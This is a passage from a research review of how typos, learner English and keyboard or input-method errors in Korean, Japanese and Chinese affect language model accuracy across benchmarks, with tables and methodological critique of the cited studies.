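Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises scores but doesn't protect against typos. On mathematics, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 with 40 typos per hundred words, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. The tuned models started higher, so a larger loss in points doesn't prove that tuning made them more fragile.

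Kodavali and Singh's MMLU results include four pairs of base and tuned models. The table shows how many points each model lost when half the words had typos.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The tuned version lost more than the untuned one in two of the four pairs and less in the other two. The tuned Gemma 7B lost more despite a lower clean score (50 against 62), so a higher starting score can't explain its larger loss.

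Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't make the models more robust either. Zhao and colleagues compared prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. Gemma and Qwen improved with up to three examples, but the gap between their clean and noisy scores hardly changed. For OLMo, extra examples did little and sometimes lowered the score. The questions in the examples also contained typos, but the models apparently didn't adapt to them.

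### Differences between languages

With 10 typos per hundred words, the relative drop varied widely by language. A minus sign means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
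| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text. The Hindi results fit this conclusion in all three model families, and so do the Bengali results for Gemma and Qwen. But English ranks only fifth of eight languages for Qwen, and Greek does about as well as German. Each language's average also covers a different set of tasks, which could explain some of the differences.

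This conflicts with the English results of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, who found that models mostly lost more performance in English than in other languages. A more reliable comparison would use the same tasks in every language and measure the share of words that the noise changed.

Translation followed the same pattern. The models coped better with typos when translating from English than into it. The typos were always in the source text, so this difference mainly reflects which language contained them. Translating into English meant reading misspelled Armenian or Georgian, for example.

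### Typos in learners' English

People who write in a second language often make typos as well as grammatical errors, so their questions may be harder for a model than questions with only one kind of error. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* tests this on four models and six tasks, using questions rewritten in learners' English.

The study's main conclusion is that the two together do more harm than either alone but, on tasks with fixed answers, usually less than the sum of their separate effects. On MMLU, though, the joint loss is close to that sum for three of the four models. The table shows how far the joint loss fell short of the sum, averaged over first languages and typo rates.

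| Model | Shortfall, in points |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 11.2 |

The study gives a shortfall of 10.8 points for ChatGPT-5.2, but the shortfall calculated from its reported accuracies is almost exactly zero. The figure for LLaMA may also be wrong. LLaMA's clean score is 69.2%, the same as Qwen's, and the lightest typos lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points on standard English but by only about one point on the rewritten questions. If someone copied Qwen's clean score by mistake and LLaMA's true score is about ten points lower, LLaMA's shortfall nearly disappears too.

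In arithmetic, the loss from combining the two problems was again, on average, almost exactly the sum of the losses from each alone. On open-ended tasks, the results differed by model. In the conversation test, DeepSeek-V3.2, like ChatGPT-5.2, lost more than that sum, while Qwen lost less.

The same typos can also affect some tasks much more than others. At the highest typo rate, ChatGPT-5.2's score fell by 25 points on the instruction-following test IFEval but by less than one point on AlpacaFarm, where a judge compares its answer with a reference answer. IFEval's checks are automatic and strict, so if a prompt asks for the word "harbor" and a typo turns it into "habror", a model that copies the misspelling fails. Some of the loss on IFEval may therefore come from damaged instructions.

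### Health and legal questions

People often write health questions when they are ill or worried, so typos may be especially common in them. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo (*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, 2026). They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model trained on medical text. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and, for GPT and Llama only, answering questions about medical notes.

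Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, counting any relative drop of less than 5% as stable. Each test run appears several times among the 270 cases, once for each measure, such as accuracy and F1. When each run is counted only once, performance was stable or better in 40 of 72.

| Change to the text | Better | Stable | Worse | Lost more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
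| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Words removed | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words did the most harm, which makes sense because a misspelled word still carries some information. The typo rate is hard to compare with those in other studies because Joshi and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of the characters and in another as a share of the words, with 20% to 50% of the letters in each chosen word altered.

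Some of the improvements probably reflect the labels rather than better understanding. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was labeled "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumor, which is also reasonable. When the noise damaged "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model lost a clue that the abstract was about a tumor and gave the expected answer, which raised its score.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports a small test in which three models answered legal questions with a typo in every second, third or fourth word. All three did worse, but by different amounts, and the differences may be large enough to change their ranking. GPT-4.1 nano began several answers by remarking that the text probably contained a typo, although the prompt asked for only the chosen option. A strict scoring program could mark such an answer wrong even if the choice is right.

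### Why multi-step problems suffer

There are several possible reasons why typos lower scores in arithmetic so much.

An arithmetic problem may depend on more words than other questions do. If a model misreads 2% of the words it needs, it correctly reads 94% of questions that depend on three words, but only 74% of problems that depend on 15.

Arithmetic problems also contain less repetition. A passage may mention its main point several times, but a word problem usually gives each quantity once. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a typo's position matters, using problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, so strange-looking words do little harm unless they are needed to solve the problem.

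Their noise could also alter digits and so change the correct answer. Of the problems that the models had solved in clean form, they got 77% wrong when a swap altered a number, though much of this may be the fault of the test rather than the models. But they also got 33% wrong when the numbers were intact, and mathematics scores fell in MulTypo's test too, which leaves digits and most number words unchanged.

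An early mistake can also spread through the solution. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, a problem had "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has". The model reversed the relationship between the number of novels someone wrote this year and last year, and based the rest of its working on that error.

The best evidence that written-out steps carry errors forward is thin. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 GSM8K problems and asked it either to answer at once or to write out its steps. Swaps lowered its score from 42% to 40% when it answered at once and from 90% to 70% when it wrote out the steps, which fits the explanation. But typos from neighbouring keys raised the immediate-answer score from 42% to 50%, so results on 100 problems clearly vary a lot by chance.

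A better experiment would keep typos out of every number and write each problem in two versions, one of which states each quantity twice. If typos reduced accuracy much less on the version with repetition, the lack of repetition would be an important cause of the drop. If accuracy fell equally on both, misreadings elsewhere in the problem or errors in the working would be more likely causes.

### Repairing the question first

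Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair the text given to Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions for each combination of task and typo type. When the typos came from neighbouring keys, a spellchecker raised the number of correct answers by three on BoolQ and two on GSM8K. When the typos were swapped characters, it lowered the number by one on BoolQ and four on GSM8K. Warning the model that the text might contain typos reduced accuracy in all four tests.

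Asking the model to rewrite the question first recovered half of the accuracy lost on GSM8K to typos from neighbouring keys. On BoolQ, it lowered the score from 73% to 13% because the model also changed the passage that held the answer. Rewriting was safer with a 70-billion-parameter model, but it helped in only one of the four tests.

### What is known about stronger models

ChatGPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 points on MMLU with 10 typos per hundred words. Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, with errors in 10% of the words. They tested it with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The table gives accuracy in percent, in the order clean / neighbouring key / swap.

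| Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 88 / 77 / 87 | 89 / 70 / 86 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 95 / 79 / 88 | 91 / 83 / 90 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 83 / 77 / 86 | 86 / 63 / 78 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 97 / 93 / 82 | 96 / 87 / 73 |

Swaps may lower arithmetic scores so much mostly because they scramble the numbers. Altered numbers don't explain the other losses as easily. On BoolQ, for example, typos from neighbouring keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by at least 11 points, while the score of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, barely fell with the same kind of noise. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

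Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes typos more damaging, since typos from neighbouring keys lowered the average score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. That difference is about the smallest that 400 questions can detect. Zhuo and colleagues found the opposite for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model was more robust to scrambled words than its ordinary chat model.

The evidence doesn't settle how the strongest models handle typos, because nearly all the detailed results concern small and mid-sized open models, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4. A useful test of the strongest models would leave the numbers in the questions unchanged and add a few typos per hundred words, as in ordinary typing. It would need several thousand questions, because the loss at that rate may be only about a point.

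## Typing errors in Korean, Japanese and Chinese

MulTypo covers languages in which each key mostly puts its own character on the screen. In Korean, Japanese and Chinese, software converts keystrokes into the final characters. A generator that deletes, swaps or replaces those final characters therefore produces errors that typists rarely make and misses many that they do make.

### From keys to text

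Korean groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, each with an opening consonant, a vowel and sometimes a closing consonant. To write 감기 (*gamgi*, "a cold"), a typist presses five keys, ㄱ, ㅏ, ㅁ, ㄱ and ㅣ, and the computer assembles them into two blocks. Omitting ㅁ produces 가기 (*gagi*, "going"), which is correctly spelled. Swapping ㅏ and ㅁ produces ㄱ마기, with the first consonant left outside any block.

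Most Japanese typists spell out the sounds of a word in Latin letters. A program called an input method turns the letters into kana, the Japanese syllable signs, and offers a menu of words with that pronunciation. Typing "sanka" gives さんか, which can become 参加 ("participation") or 酸化 ("oxidation"), so a typist can press every letter key correctly and still choose the wrong word. A mistyped letter can also produce different words. "Noseru" gives 乗せる ("place on"), but hitting T instead of the neighbouring R gives "nosetu", which the input method may convert to の節, a particle followed by a word for "phrase".

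Chinese typists commonly use pinyin, which spells Mandarin in Latin letters, and leave out the tones, so "licheng" can mean 里程 (*lǐchéng*, "mileage") or 历程 (*lìchéng*, "course" or "history"). Swapping two letters turns "di er" (第二, "second") into "di re", which appears on the screen as 地热 ("geothermal heat").

### Korean: errors inside the syllable

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested four models on 35,030 four-option exam questions. Lee and Lee added one type of error at a time to the questions and left the answer options clean. They altered 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the syllables in each question, or removed that share of the spaces when testing missing spaces. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five rates.

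| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Closing consonant missing | Letter repeated | Space missing | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 41.4 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 46.4 |

Accuracy fell steadily as the typo rate rose. At a typo rate of 25%, EXAONE 7.8B lost up to 10.0 points and Qwen3-4B lost up to 7.0. Random guessing would score 25%, so EXAONE lost up to 45% of its above-chance accuracy.

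Lee and Lee conclude that size doesn't protect a model from typing errors, partly because swaps lowered the accuracy of the larger EXAONE model more than that of the smaller one. This difference remains after correcting for guessing, but with wrong keys and missing consonants, the two models lost almost the same share of their above-chance accuracy. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also did worse on the misspelled questions.

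The results for swaps need some caution, because the program doesn't combine the swapped letters into syllables. It turns 감기 into ㄱㅁㅏ기, while a standard keyboard would combine ㅁ and ㅏ and show ㄱ마기. The test therefore contains more stray letters than real swaps would produce.

Swaps are also rare. Lee and Lee compared their error types with a corpus of real Korean input errors and found that swaps appeared in only 3.9% of the keyboard errors. Wrong letters appeared in 39.5%, and missing spaces, which hardly affected the models, appeared in 43.5%. Weighting the five types by their real frequency would reduce EXAONE 7.8B's average loss from 3.1 points to about 2.3.

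Korean readers may not tolerate swapped letters as well as English readers do. According to *Are onsets and codas important in processing letter position?*, English readers have trouble rejecting "nakpin" as a non-word because it resembles "napkin", but the effect is much weaker in Korean, where syllable blocks show each consonant's position. *Absence of Letter Transposition Effects in Korean Word Recognition* reports no such effect. In *Representation of letter and syllable position in Korean orthographic processing*, however, swapped letters helped Korean readers judge whether two strings matched, so the result depends on the task. None of these experiments measured how well people understand whole sentences with swapped letters.

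### A remedy for Korean typos

Correcting the text before giving it to the models didn't help much. A Korean grammar corrector lowered accuracy for all four models when the typos came from hitting neighbouring keys. It often misses wrong but well-formed syllables, and it sometimes rewrites badly damaged text into a fluent question with a different meaning. Warning the models about typos didn't help reliably either.

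Lee and Lee instead propose letting the model reason step by step only when the question seems to contain a typo. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise misspelled questions. Given one clean and one misspelled question, it rates the misspelled one as more likely to contain a typo 91% to 94% of the time, even for types of error absent from its training. The model reasons before answering only if the estimated probability of a typo exceeds a threshold.

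This method kept most of the accuracy gained from reasoning on misspelled questions, while using about 37% fewer output tokens than reasoning every time. At the lowest error rate, it did no better than choosing the same number of questions at random for three of the four models, and only slightly better for the fourth.

Reasoning raised scores, but the loss from swaps grew in three of the four models. Qwen3-4B, for example, improved from 50.5% to 53.7% on clean questions and from 46.4% to 47.5% on questions with swaps, so its loss grew from 4.1 to 6.2 points.

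The selective method can hide this. With it, EXAONE 7.8B loses 2.5 points to swaps instead of 5.8, mainly because most clean questions don't get the extra reasoning. If every question got the extra reasoning, its clean score would be 49.7%, not 47.2%. A fair robustness test has to give clean and misspelled questions the same amount of reasoning.

### Japanese: wrong keys and wrong words

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. It altered 10% of the characters or words that each type of error could affect.

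| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | "sanka" becomes "sanak" | 56.2% |
| Wrong key | "noseru" becomes "nosetu" | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 参加 becomes 酸化 | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" becomes みねcらft | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | "AI" becomes "ＡＩ" | 61.0% |

Wrong keys lowered accuracy the most, followed by swaps. Both had their largest effect on everyday commonsense questions, where wrong keys lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 73.0%. On questions about Japanese culture, wrong keys lowered it from 41.8% to 37.4%, but accuracy there started much closer to chance, so it had less room to fall.

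The other three results don't prove that these errors are harmless. The program replaced only words on a preset list of homophones, and the last two errors affect only Latin letters and, for wide characters, digits. Questions without any of these words or characters stayed the same. Mibayashi and Ohshima don't report how many questions changed, so the small average loss from homophones could mean that models handle them well or that the test contained few of them.

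In one question that did change, 現在 ("currently") became 原罪 ("original sin"), which is also pronounced *genzai*. The model still answered correctly. The question began with "2024", so "currently" added little. Replacing "participation" with "oxidation" in a chemistry question could do more harm.

Small differences may also be random. One model scored 3.7 points higher with wide letters and digits, although they add no information.

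The program also produces some text that a real input method wouldn't. When "tango" ("word") becomes "hango", it writes 派n後, with a Latin "n" in the middle, whereas a Japanese input method would convert "hango" to はんご. Similarly, the program turns "sanak" into 三亜k, but an input method would first convert it to さなk. The losses from wrong and swapped keys are therefore partly due to strings that users would not see. Running the altered keystrokes through a real input method would show how large that part is.

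### Chinese: asking people to retype the test

In *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected typing errors from people rather than simulating them. Three people retyped every Chinese test question, each with a different input method, because the programs suggest different words in different orders. The typists had to type at about 40 characters per minute and could not correct their mistakes.

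In a sample of 240 sentences, 56% of the errors came from choosing the wrong word after typing the right pinyin, and 44% from typing the wrong pinyin. A generator that only changes letters would miss the word-choice errors. Some typists also used abbreviations. One typed "yjl" for 要尽力 (*yào jìnlì*, "must do one's best") and got 药剂量 (*yào jìliàng*, "drug dose").

The table shows the results for typed input. The last column uses only the lowest-scoring of the three versions of each item.

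| Task | Clean | Average of three versions | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising sentences with the same meaning | 78.9 | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Recognising sentences with different meanings | 65.8 | 81.9 | 65.9 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 69.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 44.9 | 28.9 | 12.0 |
| Translating into English (BLEU) | 23.2 | 16.4 | 9.4 |

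The first two rows come from one model, which seems to rely partly on how many words two sentences share. Typos reduce this overlap, so the model labels more pairs "different", which lowers its accuracy on matching pairs and raises it on the others. With both groups weighted equally, accuracy fell by 10 points, a much smaller drop than in the first row.

Si and colleagues also tried a commercial typo corrector. It raised the database score by 1.4 points and the translation score by 1.2, left reading comprehension unchanged, and lowered accuracy on the matching pairs by 2.8 points. Typos are hard for a corrector to detect when the wrong word is itself correctly written.

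READIN's errors come from real typing, but the error rate is probably too high. Between 17% and 19% of the characters were wrong, and people who can reread a message would correct some of them. The models tested are also much older and smaller than current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### Can readers recover the intended word?

For *CSCD-NS*, Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022) collected spelling errors from posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. In 49.4% of the errors, the wrong word was a valid word of at least two characters, compared with an average of 23.3% in three older collections of learners' errors. The real share of valid words is higher, because the researchers counted all one-character words separately, even valid ones such as 因 ("because") in place of 应 ("should").

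Readers can recover many of these words from context and sound. More than 97% of the errors sounded the same or nearly the same as the right word, so a reader can often find the word by saying the text aloud. But Hu, Meng and Zhou discarded sentences that were ambiguous or had several reasonable corrections, so their collection can't measure how often readers fail to recover the right word.

Evidence from Japanese suggests that people find wrong conversions harder to judge than other typos. In *Building a Japanese Typo Dataset from Wikipedia's Revision History*, Tanaka, Murawaki and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers sentences before and after a correction, without saying which was which. A majority preferred the corrected version in 88.8% of cases with extra characters, but in only 69.8% of cases with wrong conversions. In another 7.5% of the wrong-conversion cases, a majority preferred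 the supposed error. Some of these supposed errors may have been acceptable variants. For example, editors often change 製作 to 制作, but both words mean "production" and sound the same, and few people outside the media industry know the difference.

These errors may therefore be recoverable less often than typical English typos, though none of the studies compares the languages directly. Language models are also worse at correcting them. When a wrong character had the right sound, GPT-4 scored 71.1 if the result wasn't a valid multi-character word and 61.1 if it was, on a scale that penalizes both missed errors and false corrections.

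### Counting errors by keystroke

The same small mistake can look very different depending on what the tester counts.

| Intended text | Text on screen | What went wrong | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| garden | gsrden | 1 of 6 keys | 1 of 6 |
| 감기 | 가기 | 1 of 5 keys | 1 of 2 |
| 第二 ("di er") | 地热 ("di re") | One swap among 4 keys | 2 of 2 |
| 参加 ("sanka") | 酸化 | Wrong choice from the menu | 2 of 2 |

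A 10% character error rate therefore means far more typing errors in English than in Japanese. Measuring errors per word doesn't solve the problem, because Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, and a typo can change where a program splits the text into words.

Typo rates in different writing systems can be compared by counting slips per hundred keystrokes. If a Korean syllable takes 2.5 keystrokes on average, Lee and Lee's rates of 5% to 25% of syllables amount to 2 to 10 slips per hundred keystrokes. If an English word takes six keystrokes, including the space, Zhao and colleagues' rates of 10 to 70 typos per hundred words amount to about 1.7 to 12. The two ranges are similar, although the original percentages look very different. Wrong menu choices need a separate count, such as errors per hundred conversions, because the typist may have pressed every letter key correctly.

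Edit distance has the same weakness. The Japanese words 貼り付け ("paste") and 磔 ("crucifixion") are both pronounced *haritsuke* but share no characters. A filter that keeps only small edits would discard this pair, even though the typist made only one wrong choice. Tanaka and colleagues therefore compare the pronunciation of the two versions to find conversion errors.

A generator for these languages should alter the keystrokes and let a real input method produce the text. Hu, Meng and Zhou did this for Chinese. Their program enters the correct text up to a chosen word, because input methods use the preceding text to rank their suggestions. It then types the word's pinyin, sometimes with a slip, and picks a wrong word from the menu. To check whether the errors resembled real ones, the researchers trained a spelling corrector on them and tested it on the Weibo posts. It scored 46.7, compared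 with 19.6 for a corrector trained on errors from a fixed list of easily confused characters.

Even when the errors are realistic, native readers need to sort the items by the procedure described earlier, because many of them produce other correctly written words.
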